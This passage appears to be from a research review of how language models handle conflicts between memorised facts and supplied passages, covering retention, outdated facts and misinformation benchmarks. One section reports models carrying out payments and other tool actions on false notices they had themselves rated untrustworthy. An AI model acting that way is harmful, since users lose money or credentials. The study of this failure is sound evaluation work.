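| Natural Questions | 1.4% | 79.6% | 1.7% | 76.9% | 1.7% | 84.0% |
| SQuAD | 0.4% | 90.3% | 0.1% | 88.9% | 0.1% | 95.5% |
| NewsQA | 0.8% | 72.0% | 0.5% | 72.7% | 0.5% | 77.5% |
| TriviaQA | 3.4% | 79.3% | 6.2% | 74.3% | 12.0% | 67.1% |
| SearchQA | 2.2% | 61.5% | 3.4% | 69.5% | 5.4% | 72.2% |
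| HotpotQA | 1.3% | 79.6% | 1.2% | 82.3% | 1.3% | 87.0% |
| Average | 1.6% | 77.0% | 2.2% | 77.4% | 3.5% | 80.6% |

The four open models kept their wrong answers in 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases. When Longpre and colleagues swapped the answers in passages, T5 models kept the original answer in up to 20 percent of cases after training on Natural Questions and up to 75 percent after training on NewsQA.

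About 21 percent of the answers from Llama 2 7B and Mixtral were "incorrect updates", but many of these were not mistakes. The researchers read 100 of Mixtral's incorrect updates on Natural Questions. In 10 cases the model had given another correct answer, in 13 the expected answer was wrong, and in 42 the answer had the wrong format. The full set of published counts adds up to 102, so these figures are approximate. If the sample is typical, Mixtral's true success rate on these questions was at least 82 percent.

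The retention rates could also be underestimates, because an answer counts as kept only if the model repeats it exactly. A model that changed "malaria" to "a malarial fever" would count as having updated incorrectly. However, in the same sample, only 13 answers came from the wrong part of the passage and 4 from outside it. If all 17 were reworded versions of the prior answer, Mixtral's retention on Natural Questions would still be only about 5 percent, up from 1.7.

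The figures for TriviaQA look like an exception, since the models that knew more seemed more stubborn. The counts suggest a different explanation.

| Model | Correct closed-book, of 7,785 | Wrong answers left in the test | Share kept | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5,169 | 2,555 | 3.4% | about 87 |
| Llama 2 70B | 6,366 | 1,357 | 4.0% | about 54 |
| Mixtral | 6,535 | 1,185 | 6.2% | about 73 |
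| GPT-3.5 | 6,947 | 766 | 12.0% | about 92 |

The number of kept answers shows no clear trend, while the number of questions in the test falls sharply. We would expect this if some of the kept answers were correct and the scoring had wrongly rejected them. For GPT-3.5, 13 such errors per 1,000 correct answers would account for all 92 kept answers, if the entailment checker missed them too. The published results do not show whether this happened. But the share of faulty items will tend to grow as models learn more, and Kortukov and colleagues expect that stronger models will need more specialised questions.

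### Parametric bias

The researchers read the cases in which a model kept its wrong answer and noticed that the passage often mentioned that answer. For example, one model was asked who the main performer was at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show. It answered Beyoncé without the passage, and gave the same answer after reading that Coldplay headlined with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests.

Kortukov and colleagues use the term parametric bias for a model's greater tendency to keep its wrong answer when that answer also appears in the passage. Llama 2 7B's wrong answer appeared in 5 to 28 percent of all passages, depending on the collection, but in 32 to 88 percent of the passages where the model kept its answer. When the passage contained the wrong answer, Llama 2 7B kept it 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points more often, Mixtral 2.1 to 10.0 points more often, and GPT-3.5 up to 21.4 points more often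 on TriviaQA.

On Natural Questions, the passage contained Llama 2 7B's own wrong answer for 615 items. By calculation from the published averages, the model kept its answer in about 9.4 percent of those cases and 0.6 percent of the others. The model therefore usually gave up its wrong answer even when the passage mentioned it.

The comparison does not show that memory caused these failures. Beyoncé did perform in the show, so a careless reader with no prior answer might also pick her. The team therefore ran two experiments that changed the passage.

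In one experiment, the researchers masked the wrong answer in the passage by replacing its first token with a space. Retention fell by at most 1.5 percentage points for Llama 2 7B, 0.4 for Mistral-7B and 1.8 for Mixtral. These reductions are sizeable relative to the low starting rates. For Llama 2 7B on SearchQA, for example, retention fell from 2.2 to 0.7 percent. But the share of correct answers mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, so the models generally switched to a different wrong answer. The researchers suspect that some of these failures come from poor reading. For Mixtral on TriviaQA, masking made no difference, and by the same calculation as above, the wrong answer was absent from the passage in roughly 60 of its 73 kept answers.

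In the other experiment, they added the wrong answer to the prompt after the passage, with the label "Unrelated text". One passage named two BBC stations that would broadcast a game, and the added line contained only "talkSPORT", the model's wrong answer. This had a larger effect:

| Model | Rise in retention | Fall in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.4 to 11.6 points | 1.0 to 13.0 points |
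| Mixtral | 2.7 to 9.9 points | 2.0 to 5.7 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4 to 9.5 points | 1.2 to 8.9 points |

Kortukov and colleagues argue that the label would keep a person from being misled, so the change reveals a bias. The change does show that the models used text they should have ignored, but the experiment has no version in which the added line names a different wrong station. Niu and colleagues found that any word already in a prompt becomes more likely in the answer, so adding a random station might also have changed the models' answers. The influence of memory would be the difference between the effects of the two added lines.

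A larger model and further training each reduced the effect but did not remove it. The added line raised retention by an average of 7.9 points for Llama 2 7B, 4.8 points for the 70B version and 4.3 points for the 7B version after training on the same kind of questions. Showing the models worked examples did not help. The problem could matter in practice because web pages often give background along with the current facts. For questions whose answers change over time, the model's closed-book answer appeared on the source page 23 to 33 percent of the time, though that answer was not always wrong.

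### Were false passages the cause of stubbornness?

Kortukov and colleagues report lower retention of memorized answers than Longpre and colleagues, and they attribute the difference to their use of realistic documents. But the two studies differ in several ways besides whether the passages are true.

| | False passages (Longpre and colleagues) | True passages (Kortukov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
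| Truth of the passage | False | True |
| Coherence | Edited by a program, with leftover clues | Unedited |
| Prior answer | Correct, and often practised in training | Wrong, and possibly a guess |
| Check of the prior answer | With the original passage | Closed-book |
| Model | T5, trained on question collections | Chat models from 2023 and 2024 |
| Instruction | None, since the model learned the task in training | Mostly to extract the answer from the passage |
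| Scoring | Exact match | BEM, plus a filter for real contradictions |

Differences in training, and in whether a model had practised the answers, could produce the whole gap. With the same kind of false passage, T5's memorization ratio was 29.5 percent on questions from its training set but 1.5 percent on new questions with unfamiliar answers. With true passages, the averages above give ratios of about 2.0 percent for Llama 2 7B and 2.8 percent for Mixtral. Chen and colleagues trained with many passages per question, which also brought the ratio for false swaps down to 3.6 percent on Natural Questions.

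**The strength of the prior answer.** A model that only guessed "malaria" should give up that answer easily. Kortukov and colleagues did not measure how confident the models were in their wrong answers, so low retention could reflect weak priors as well as good use of the passage. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that prior strength can matter a lot for a model like Llama 4 Maverick, which gave up wrong answers far more readily than correct ones, but not for GPT-5.5, which gave up nearly all of both.

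Kortukov and colleagues chose each instruction by how accurately models answered with it when given passages that always contained the correct answer. This favours wordings that make a model follow the passage, so their retention rates were measured on models that the prompt had already steered towards the passage. Zhou and colleagues showed that prompt wording and worked examples alone change how closely a model follows the same false passages.

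Si and colleagues gave Code-Davinci-002 false passages about questions it had answered correctly, with demonstrations of the task in the prompt. The model kept its answer on 4.5 percent of Natural Questions and 7.1 percent of SQuAD questions, and adopted the false answer on about 85 percent of both. With true passages, GPT-3.5 kept its answer on 1.7 percent of Natural Questions and 0.1 percent of SQuAD questions, and adopted the correct answer on 84.0 and 95.5 percent. Although the models differ, the false passages changed answers on Natural Questions about as often as the true ones did.

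The order of the question and the passage may matter too. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* reports that GPT-4o-mini relied less on its memory of the facts and was easier to mislead when an incorrect passage came before the question rather than after it. Kortukov and colleagues put the passage first.

It is harder to tell which part of an instruction has an effect. *MisleadQA* (2026) re-ran its 959 questions and changed only the prompt, telling models to stay faithful to the context. But the new prompt affected context use, reliance on outside knowledge and willingness to decline all at once, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of any single clause.

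The models that Xie and colleagues tested often kept their answers when a different answer had been swapped into an existing passage, but usually changed them when given a coherent, generated passage. This supports part of Kortukov and colleagues' explanation, since badly edited passages do make models look less likely to change their answers. It does not show that a passage has to be true to change a model's answer.

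Llama 2 7B appears in both studies, and its memorization ratio with two generated passages on PopQA was 2.6 percent, close to the 2.0 percent with true passages. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because Llama 2 7B answered about 76 percent of the PopQA questions wrongly before filtering, and the generated passages for those questions corrected its mistakes. If the model kept its original answer only on questions from the 24 percent it had answered correctly, its ratio for false passages would be about 11 percent.

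The best way to isolate the effect of truth is to give the same model both true and false passages. Ying, Cao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Intuitive or Dependent?* with multiple-choice questions from four collections. They tested which questions the model could answer without a passage, then paired each of those with a false passage and each of the others with a true one.

| Model | Kept its correct answer against a false passage | Adopted the correct answer from a true passage |
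|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50% | 88% |
| Bard | 54% | 68% |
| Claude (2023) | 34% | 57% |
| ChatGPT | 32% | 79% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24% | 62% |

GPT-4 followed false passages at most 50 percent of the time and true ones 88 percent of the time. For ChatGPT, the figures were at most 68 percent and 79 percent. The models saw true passages only when their own answers were wrong, so the difference could arise because the passages were true or because the models' priors were weak. *ClashEval*, which also tested corrections alongside errors, has the same problem.

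A third kind of item, a true passage that contradicts a model's wrong answer, would separate the effect of the passage's content from the effect of the model's prior. Suppose a model answers malaria when asked which illness Tesla had. One passage correctly says cholera, and an equally well-written one falsely says typhoid. Both contradict the same wrong answer, so if the model adopts cholera more often than typhoid, the content of the passage must matter. Comparing the typhoid case with a false passage that contradicts a correct answer would show the effect of the prior.

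Some later evidence suggests that when a prompt simply supplies a passage, its truth may make little difference to whether the model follows it. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024), GPT-4o-mini answered 81.7 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly without a passage, 96.0 percent with a true one and 12.3 percent with a false one. The false passages must have changed at least 85 percent of the answers it got right without a passage.

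*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models from the Qwen, Phi and Llama families on misleading passages. Among the 2,350 replies in which a model gave an answer, 59.6 percent repeated the false answer from the passage, 36.2 percent gave another wrong answer and 4.3 percent were correct. The models may not have known all of the answers beforehand, so the 4.3 percent does not measure how often they kept an answer they knew well. Still, the results give no evidence that false passages make models stick to what they already knew.

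These results support the finding that the tested models seldom kept a wrong answer when given a clear, true passage. They do not support the idea that false passages generally caused the stubbornness seen earlier. Practised answers and incoherent edits can each produce high retention, and when neither is present, retention can be low even with false passages.

### What a set of correct passages cannot test

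Kortukov and colleagues assume perfect retrieval: each question comes with one relevant passage that always contains the correct answer. A program that copied the right phrase from any passage, however absurd its claim, would therefore score 100 percent, so the test cannot distinguish a model that weighs the evidence from one that accepts whatever it reads.

Ying and colleagues average a model's scores on true and false passages. A model that always followed the passage would score 100 percent with true passages and 0 percent with false ones, for an average of 50. GPT-4 averaged 69, but ChatGPT averaged only 56. On a test with only true passages, the model that always followed the passage would have scored higher than both.

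The researchers acknowledge this limit. They describe responding correctly to a good document as a necessary step, and checking whether a document is relevant and reliable as a separate one. They also note that updating is not always desirable, because a service provider may want some of a model's rules to hold whatever a user writes in the prompt.

The design also does not show whether the model changed its belief, since a model told to extract its answer from the passage should answer "cholera" either way. Because every document is correct, the test cannot measure how often the model rejects a false claim, which an operator needs to know if their search component sometimes returns unreliable pages.

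## Outdated facts

The models that Kortukov and colleagues corrected were wrong for many reasons. When a fact has changed since training, the reason is clear, because the model's answer used to be right. In an example from *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026), a model whose training data ends in 2024 names the San Diego Padres as the baseball player Juan Soto's team, while a passage reports that he joined the New York Mets in 2025. The passage is true, so the tester doesn't have to invent a falsehood to create the conflict.

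A model also has more reason to trust a document over its memory when the fact may have changed since training. Suppose a model was 99 percent sure of a player's club and birthplace when its training ended, 30 percent of players change clubs in the following year, and one document in 100 is wrong. If a document names a different club, the odds are about 44 to 1 that it is right, whereas a document that names a different birthplace is as likely to be wrong as right. A test that uses only false passages can show whether a model follows them more readily on changeable subjects, but not whether this helps it accept correct updates and reject errors.

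### Where the items come from

Researchers usually start from Wikidata, because many of its statements carry dates. Wallat and colleagues took a copy from 3 December 2025 and looked for changeable facts, such as a person's team or political office, with a date in 2025. They used these dates instead of comparing an older copy with a newer one, because editors also correct and add old facts, which would look like recent changes. They collected 2,350 updated facts this way, and 2,381 stable ones such as birthplaces and parents. For each question, the open model Qwen3-14B then made up a plausible wrong answer and wrote a passage supporting it. It also wrote a passage supporting the right answer, based on the subject's Wikipedia page.

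The two groups overlap somewhat. Of the updated questions, 441 are about which award someone received, and a new award doesn't make an older one wrong. The stable group includes 650 questions about religion, political party and citizenship, which people can change. When the researchers asked Qwen3-14B whether the facts could change, it said yes for 32 percent of the stable ones and 85 percent of the updated ones.

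*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* uses stricter criteria. Its 8,746 items all concern posts that one person holds at a time, such as head of state or head coach. The earlier holder's term must end when the next one begins, and the earlier holder must have served long enough to appear often in training text.

Each item works only with models trained before the change. Once a model has learned the new fact, the passage agrees with its memory and the conflict disappears. Wallat and colleagues rejected EvoWiki, an earlier dataset of changes between 2021 and 2024, partly because many current models had trained on text from mid- or late 2024. They also objected that EvoWiki counts a fact as stable if it just happened not to change in that period, such as an athlete staying at the same club. Their own questions will become outdated too. Anyone can rebuild the set from a newer copy of Wikidata, but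 the new scores won't be directly comparable with the old ones because the questions will be different.

It is also hard to know exactly where a model's knowledge ends. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, one of the tested models, has a cutoff of March 2025, so it may have seen some of the changes. Without a passage, the models answered 4 to 12 percent of the updated questions correctly, which the researchers attribute to lucky guesses and to early announcements in training data.

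A model may also know the newer fact and still give the old one, as in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. The four open models in that study favoured the older office-holder on 53 to 54 percent of all items. Of the items where a model could give the newer name, it preferred the older one on 4 to 10 percent until the question included a date. In such cases a passage may only cue a fact the model has already learned. A tester can check for this by asking the question closed-book with a date before supplying the passage.

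### Whether models consider that a fact can change

Wallat and colleagues focused on two situations. In one, the model should accept a true passage about a recent change. In the other, it should reject a false passage that contradicts a stable fact, if it knows that fact. In the standard prompt, they told models to "critically evaluate whether the context should be trusted" and not to use the passage just because it was there.

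A second prompt added the current date and the model's training cutoff. A third also told the model to consider whether the answer would change over time. The table shows how often six open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, gave the passage's answer.

| Model | True update, standard | True update, dates | True update, dates and change | False passage on a stable fact, standard | False passage on a stable fact, dates and change |
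|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 68.0% | 72.7% | 72.9% | 76.4% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.2% | 82.2% | 79.5% | 94.0% | 91.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.5% | 81.8% | 78.5% | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 86.4% | 87.1% | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5% | 63.8% | 71.6% | 58.6% | 62.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7% | 70.6% | 74.5% | 57.8% | 57.5% |

With the standard prompt, every model except GPT-OSS-120B followed false passages about stable facts more often than true reports of a change. Following some of the false passages is reasonable, because the models couldn't answer every question about stable facts from memory. Without a passage, Qwen3-8B answered 43 percent of these questions correctly and GPT-OSS-120B 57 percent. With the false passage, these figures fell to 11 and 34 percent, so both models also gave up many correct answers.

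The researchers also had Qwen3-14B check whether the models' written reasoning identified a conflict and resolved it by considering how likely the fact was to change. Its judgments matched a human's 94 percent of the time on 50 examples. With the standard prompt, it found such reasoning in about 3 to 36 percent of cases for updated facts, depending on the model, but in at most 1.3 percent for stable facts. The reasoning almost never included the argument that a passage must be wrong because, for example, birthplaces don't change.

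Models seem to represent the difference between changeable and unchanging facts internally. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six older models to separate the two. The classifiers were right 74 to 89 percent of the time on kinds of fact not seen in training, compared with 60 to 64 percent for a classifier that used only the wording of the statements.

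The models discussed change much more often when the prompt asked about it. For GPT-OSS-120B, the share of reasoning about updated facts that used the likelihood of change rose from 20 to 61 percent. Its accuracy on those questions rose by 11 percentage points and GPT-OSS-20B's rose by 20, but the dates alone produced more than half of each gain. The other models gained less than 7 points or lost a few. OLMo's published figures for the third prompt are identical to those for the standard prompt, which may be a copying error. None of the models became much better at rejecting false passages about stable facts, and two became somewhat worse.

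One published reasoning trace suggests that the dates helped because, without one, a model may mistake a current report for a prediction. The model was asked which club the footballer Adriano Grimaldi plays for. It first wrote that the passage "might be hypothetical", since "As of 2025" was later than its own cutoff, but then treated the passage as relevant because the question was about December 2025.

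The judge also checked three steps separately: noticing the conflict, recognising whether the fact can change, and using that to decide. With false passages about stable facts, Qwen3-8B noticed a conflict only 17 percent of the time, although it had answered half of these questions correctly beforehand. GPT-OSS-120B noticed a conflict 42 percent of the time and considered whether the fact could change 79 percent of the time, but used that to decide only 3.5 percent of the time.

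These figures are rough. With true updates, the judge found that GPT-OSS-120B noticed a conflict in 20 percent of cases but used the fact's changeability in 63 percent. These rates are hard to reconcile if the model must notice a conflict before it can use changeability. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect what determined the answer.

### Are unchanging facts easier to overturn?

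*DYNAMICQA* tests the hypothesis that changing facts are harder to update because a model may have learned several competing answers to the same question. It uses 2,500 static questions, 2,495 temporal ones and 694 disputable ones. The static and temporal questions come from PopQA and are separated by how often editors had changed the fact in Wikidata. The disputable ones come from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects in which one editor had reversed another's change. Models saw a Wikipedia passage either in its original form or with the answer replaced by a similar name or value.

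To measure disagreement within a model's memory, the team used semantic entropy. They sampled ten answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated:

SE = −(1/V) Σ log p(g), summed over the V groups

Here p(g) is the total probability of the answers in a group. The score should be high when a model gives many different answers. But a longer answer has a lower probability, so ten identical long answers can also score high. The published averages lie between 10 and 19, while ordinary entropy for ten answers can't exceed about 2.3 nats. This effect of length may be one reason why the score did not clearly separate the types of fact. Llama 2 7B scored slightly lower on temporal questions than on static ones. Across the temporal questions, the score was uncorrelated with how far the passage shifted the model's answers (r = 0.003).

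The passages had a clearer effect. The table shows how often each model changed its answer to the one in the passage.

| Model | Static | Temporal | Disputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5% | 51.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.5% | 44.8% | 59.5% |

The team concluded that the facts that most need updating are the hardest to update through context, and attributed this to competing answers in the model's memory.

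However, only a small part of the gap comes from models keeping their old answers. Llama 2 kept its answer in 6.2 percent of static cases and 9.4 percent of temporal ones, which accounts for about 3 of the 17 points. In the remaining cases, it already agreed with the passage or gave a third answer. Since it knew fewer of the temporal answers, the rest of the gap probably comes from third answers. That could be because the temporal passages were harder to read, for example if they mentioned several possible answers.

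*Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) re-ran the experiments and got the same pattern, also with three sizes of Gemma 3, a newer family of open models. But it found that the original program had miscalculated closed-book accuracy. The corrected figures for Llama 2 were 23.0 percent on static questions and 17.7 percent on temporal ones, so on most questions the model had no correct answer to overturn. The labels were also doubtful. Of the 2,495 "temporal" facts, 1,369 had an edit count of 2, only one more than the static facts, and many edits may be corrections or synonyms. Some questions are about facts that don't change, such as who directed a film.

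Fierro and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, that changing facts are easier to update. They classified facts as changeable or unchanging by type, so a person's sports team counts as changeable and a native language does not. They tested each model only on facts it had recalled correctly with high confidence, and presented the new fact in the form "Imagine that … Then …", which encourages the model to answer as if the fact were true. Llama 2 7B gave the new answer for 72.5 percent of changeable facts and 56.6 percent of unchanging facts that have only one correct answer.

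Dey and colleagues applied each team's method to the other team's questions. The results for the chat version of Llama 2 7B show where the disagreement comes from:

| Questions | Method | Unchanging facts updated | Changing facts updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DYNAMICQA* | *DYNAMICQA* (passage) | 72.5% | 57.7% |
| *DYNAMICQA* | *MuLan* ("Imagine that") | 44.3% | 26.6% |
| *MuLan* | *DYNAMICQA* (passage) | 70.4% | 79.5% |
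| *MuLan* | *MuLan* ("Imagine that") | 38.7% | 52.4% |

The direction of the difference depends on the questions, not the method. The same was true of most other models, although the base version of Llama 2 updated both kinds of fact in *DYNAMICQA* about equally often. On the *MuLan* questions, facts that change over time were easier to update for only the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The difference was less than 1 point for the smaller and larger versions.

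Newer work therefore reproduces the *DYNAMICQA* result on *DYNAMICQA*'s own questions but doesn't confirm that models resist updates to changing facts. Jeripity Venkata found that edit counts predicted nothing on PopQA, which also suggests that they are a poor measure of change. Wallat and colleagues, who used changes with known dates, found that models accepted false passages about stable and updated facts at similar rates.

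### Documents older than the model

A conflict can also arise when a search returns an old article to a model that has learned a newer fact. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) is about outdated documents that override a model's correct answers. Most of the tests above don't cover this case. *DYNAMICQA* and *MuLan* replace the answer with another of the same type, not specifically the previous one. Wallat and colleagues' false passage about Soto names his former team, the Padres, but claims that he moved there in early 2025, so it is invented news and not an old report. *ConflictBank*'s temporal passages describe invented future events. Chen, Zhang and Choi did use outdated text for some of their conflicts in 2022, but with models based on T5.

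Researchers also know little about how a document's date affects the answer. Wallat and colleagues told models that a passage was from 2023 or 2025, or gave no date. When the passages reported true updates, GPT-OSS-120B used the likelihood of change in 35.6 percent of its reasoning with the 2023 label, 20.2 percent with the 2025 label and 28.1 percent with no label. These figures don't measure how the date affected the answers. The 2023 label was also false because the passages reported changes from 2025, and a model may have reacted to that contradiction.

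Another experiment moved the current year and the dates in the passages forward. Qwen3-8B used the likelihood of change slightly less often after a one-year shift and more often after a shift of five or ten years.

Augenstein reports that, in the fact-checking data that Hagström and colleagues collected, models used evidence published after a claim more than evidence published before it. The date itself may not be the cause, because fact-checks always come after the claims they examine, and their direct language may be why models use them more.

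The changes of office-holder in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* would suit a test of how models handle outdated documents. The tester would first find the questions on which a model names the current office-holder closed-book, then give it an old article about the predecessor, with and without the date. Even without a date, a model that remembers the order of office-holders could infer that the article is old. A randomly chosen false name would not provide this clue.

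Like *ClashEval*, the test would also need cases where the document is right, such as new articles given to models with outdated memories. The closed-book check would remove many items, because an old article doesn't conflict with the memory of a model that still gives the older name.

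## False claims that circulate in the world

Unlike an outdated fact, the claim that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon was never true, but people have repeated it for generations. It probably appears many times in a language model's training data, along with articles that explain why it is wrong. The claim that the Virgin Mary appeared to Kiyomori at Lourdes is probably absent from that data, because a program made it up.

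A falsehood that spreads is usually believable and comes with reasons, unlike one made by swapping a name. For example, the Great Wall is thousands of kilometres long, so it seems like it should be visible from far away, and the reader has to think of its width to see the mistake.

### The prior answer to a myth

If a tester asks a model, without supplying any context, which human structure astronauts can see from the Moon, it might answer "the Great Wall" because the question assumes there is one. If the tester asks whether the wall is visible from the Moon, the same model might say no, because the question resembles the headline of an article debunking the myth. The wording can therefore affect whether the test records the myth or the truth as the model's prior answer.

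A correct "no" can also have different causes. The model may have learned how wide the wall is, or only that people call the claim a myth. Of the two, only the width would help it judge a similar claim about a motorway.

Most false claims are new. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,090 claims from a 2024 archive of fact-checks with 4,298 from 2023. Depending on the topic, only 1 to 5 percent of the 2024 claims had even loosely similar wording to a 2023 claim on the same topic. The comparison relied on shared words, so it would miss a rumour that returned in different terms. The types of claim changed less. Claims that a picture or video shows some event made up 12.3 percent of the archive in 2023 and 14.9 percent in 2024. A model that remembers the refutations of last year's rumours will therefore seldom encounter the same rumours again, but it will encounter similar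 ones.

### Fact-checked claims and evidence from the web

In 2024, Hagström and colleagues collected fact-checked claims and web evidence in a dataset called DRUID. For each claim, they took the summary of the fact-checker's article and added up to four passages from the web. To find the passages, they collected the top 20 results from both Google and Bing, split the pages into paragraphs, and used a program to rank the paragraphs by relevance.

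Their score, accumulated context usage (ACU), starts with how much a passage *e* changes the probability that a model gives to each answer *t* ("True", "False" or "None") to a claim *c*:

Δ(t) = [p(t | c, e) − p(t | c)] / [1 − p(t | c)], if the probability rises

Δ(t) = [p(t | c, e) − p(t | c)] / p(t | c), if it falls

Δ is therefore the size of the change as a share of the largest possible change in that direction. ACU is the average over the three answers:

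ACU = (1/3) Σ D(t) · Δ(t)

D(t) is +1 for the answer that the passage supports and −1 for the other two. In an invented example, a model gives "True" a probability of 50 percent, "False" 40 percent and "None" 10 percent. After it reads a passage that refutes the claim, the probabilities become 20, 76 and 4 percent. The probability of "False" has risen by 36 percentage points out of a possible 60, and each of the others has lost 60 percent of its value, so the ACU is 0.6. A score of 1 means that the model moved completely to the passage's answer. A negative score, which the researchers call context repulsion, means that it moved away from that answer.

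A model scores higher on ACU when it moves towards what the passage says, whether or not the passage is right. A model that accepts a false claim after reading a bad website can score as well as one that rejects it after reading a correction.

Hagström and colleagues compared DRUID with CounterFact and ConflictQA, the set of generated passages from Xie and colleagues, after rewriting the latter two as claims with evidence. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. On the two synthetic sets, both models followed supporting passages much more than refuting ones, and refuting passages often had negative scores. On DRUID, negative scores were rare, supporting passages had less effect than in the synthetic sets, and refuting passages had more.

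Hagström and colleagues think the synthetic results, which on their own might suggest that models resist contradiction, more likely reflect the passages used. CounterFact's passages are single sentences to which the models assigned very low probability. In ConflictQA, Llama 2 7B wrote the claims and ChatGPT wrote some of the supporting evidence, and models tend to use text that agrees with what they would have written.

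No single feature of the DRUID passages was a good predictor of how much a model would use them. The features tested included length, ease of reading, words shared with the claim and references to other sources. Shared words were the best predictor for supporting passages in ConflictQA but predicted little in DRUID. Passages from fact-checking sites had more influence when they refuted a claim, perhaps partly because they give several arguments against it.

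### Real claims beside invented ones

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the same group, compares seven techniques for controlling how much a model uses its context, such as special prompts, further training and adjustments to attention heads. It covers 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1, and uses DRUID, CounterFact and swapped passages from Natural Questions.

With three of the techniques, every model gave the false answer close to 100 percent of the time on CounterFact's false sentences. The techniques did not produce comparable gains on Natural Questions and DRUID. The best average over supporting and conflicting passages was 100 percent on CounterFact and 74 percent on each of the other two sets. A developer who tested a technique only on CounterFact would therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

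The model features that correlated with following a conflicting passage also differed between the sets. The table gives these correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, with no technique applied. The team calculated the correlations for instruction training and size only within the Qwen 2.5 family.

| Feature of the model | CounterFact | Natural Questions, swapped | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| More confident answer without the passage | −0.44 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
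| Trained to follow instructions | −0.36 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Larger | −0.01 | 0.09 | −0.08 |

Confident models resisted CounterFact's false sentences but scored higher on DRUID's conflicts. Unlike CounterFact's false sentences, many of the passages DRUID labels "conflicting" don't settle the claim, and the expected answer is "None". The DRUID score therefore partly measures whether a model recognises weak evidence, which models trained to follow instructions are probably better at. The higher score doesn't mean that confident models gave in more easily to real falsehoods.

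The team also reports that larger models generally did worse on CounterFact, and suggests that their knowledge is harder to override. But size made almost no difference within the Qwen family, so the pattern may come from other differences between the models.

### New stories and archived rumours

A model should not remember refutations of claims about events after its training cutoff. Kanaan and colleagues had four language models write misleading stories about recent events in elections, public services, health, finance and education. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four, then kept the 8,201 of 10,794 stories that it judged believable and likely to spread.

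Two people checked 150 of the stories that passed and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. They often disagreed on whether a story was true or unverifiable, but agreed completely on which ones were problematic. Asking for misinformation and then selecting for believability had mostly produced ordinary, accurate text, such as a warning that criminals use slightly misspelled bank addresses to steal passwords.

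For comparison, the researchers collected 490 false claims from PolitiFact, Snopes and FactCheck.org, and 466 news items from AP and NPR. Models rated the credibility of everything on a scale from 1 to 7. Llama 3.1 8B rated genuine information 0.38 points above the generated stories, but rated real news 2.18 points above the collected false claims. For Gemma 2 27B, the gaps were 0.61 and 2.09.

Most of the generated stories were not false, so the small gap for them may have been the right response rather than a sign that models recognise old rumours but miss new ones. Kanaan and colleagues suspect that the models partly recognised the archived claims from training. But the claims date from September 2024 or later, after the release of both models, so neither can have trained on those fact-checks. Their training data could have included older versions of the same rumours, or the claims may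 have sounded less plausible than AP's reporting. Leaving out claims with quotations, phrases such as "Says X claims" or the names of American politicians hardly changed the gaps.

### Rating a notice and acting on it

The same team tested whether a low credibility rating keeps a model from acting on a claim. The generated stories did not call for any action, so the researchers wrote 196 false notices that did, such as a demand for payment or a change of meeting place, and paired each with a legitimate notice. A model first rated a notice's credibility, and the user then asked it to do what the notice required, using simulated tools for payments, forms, messages and calendars.

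| Model | Acted on false notice, no rating | Acted after rating it | Acted when it had rated it 3 or lower | Acted on genuine notice after rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 89% |

All five models often acted on notices that they had rated as untrustworthy. When they were not asked for a rating, the rate of harmful actions was 15 percentage points higher on average, so asking for the rating changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Testers face a similar problem when they check a model's prior knowledge and then show it a passage in the same conversation.

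Much of the gap between rating and action comes from the user's request. When the user only forwarded the notice and left the decision to the model, harmful actions fell to 54 percent of their earlier level. Among notices the models distrusted, the rate of harmful actions fell from 67 to 27 percent. But actions on genuine notices fell by a similar proportion, so the models were acting less in general rather than telling the notices apart better.

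Gemini's responses also depended on the stakes. It refused all 79 notices that sought payments or login details. It acted on 48 percent of the 117 about schedules, places and procedures, although it had rated those 117 only 1.70 on average. A model can't check whether a fictional school has moved a meeting, and a wrong calendar entry does less damage than a lost password.

Falsehoods already in circulation gave similar results. The team adapted 104 fact-checked claims and 100 fraudulent text messages, and the four open models acted on 65 to 99 percent of the items they had rated 3 or lower. Few false claims suit this test, because only about 2.1 percent of those in the wider archive ask the reader to do anything.

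Kanaan and colleagues say their ratings are expressed judgments, not internal beliefs. A model's actions don't reveal its beliefs either, because it may be going along with a claim it doesn't believe.

### Evidence that is hard to refute

False claims in circulation often come with evidence that a reader can't easily disprove. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, measured how far such evidence raises a model's belief in a false claim. GPT-4.1 turned news articles into 4,800 false claims at three levels of difficulty, the hardest of which stayed close to the original article, and wrote evidence for them. The tested models rated their belief in the claims from 1 to 5, with and without the evidence.

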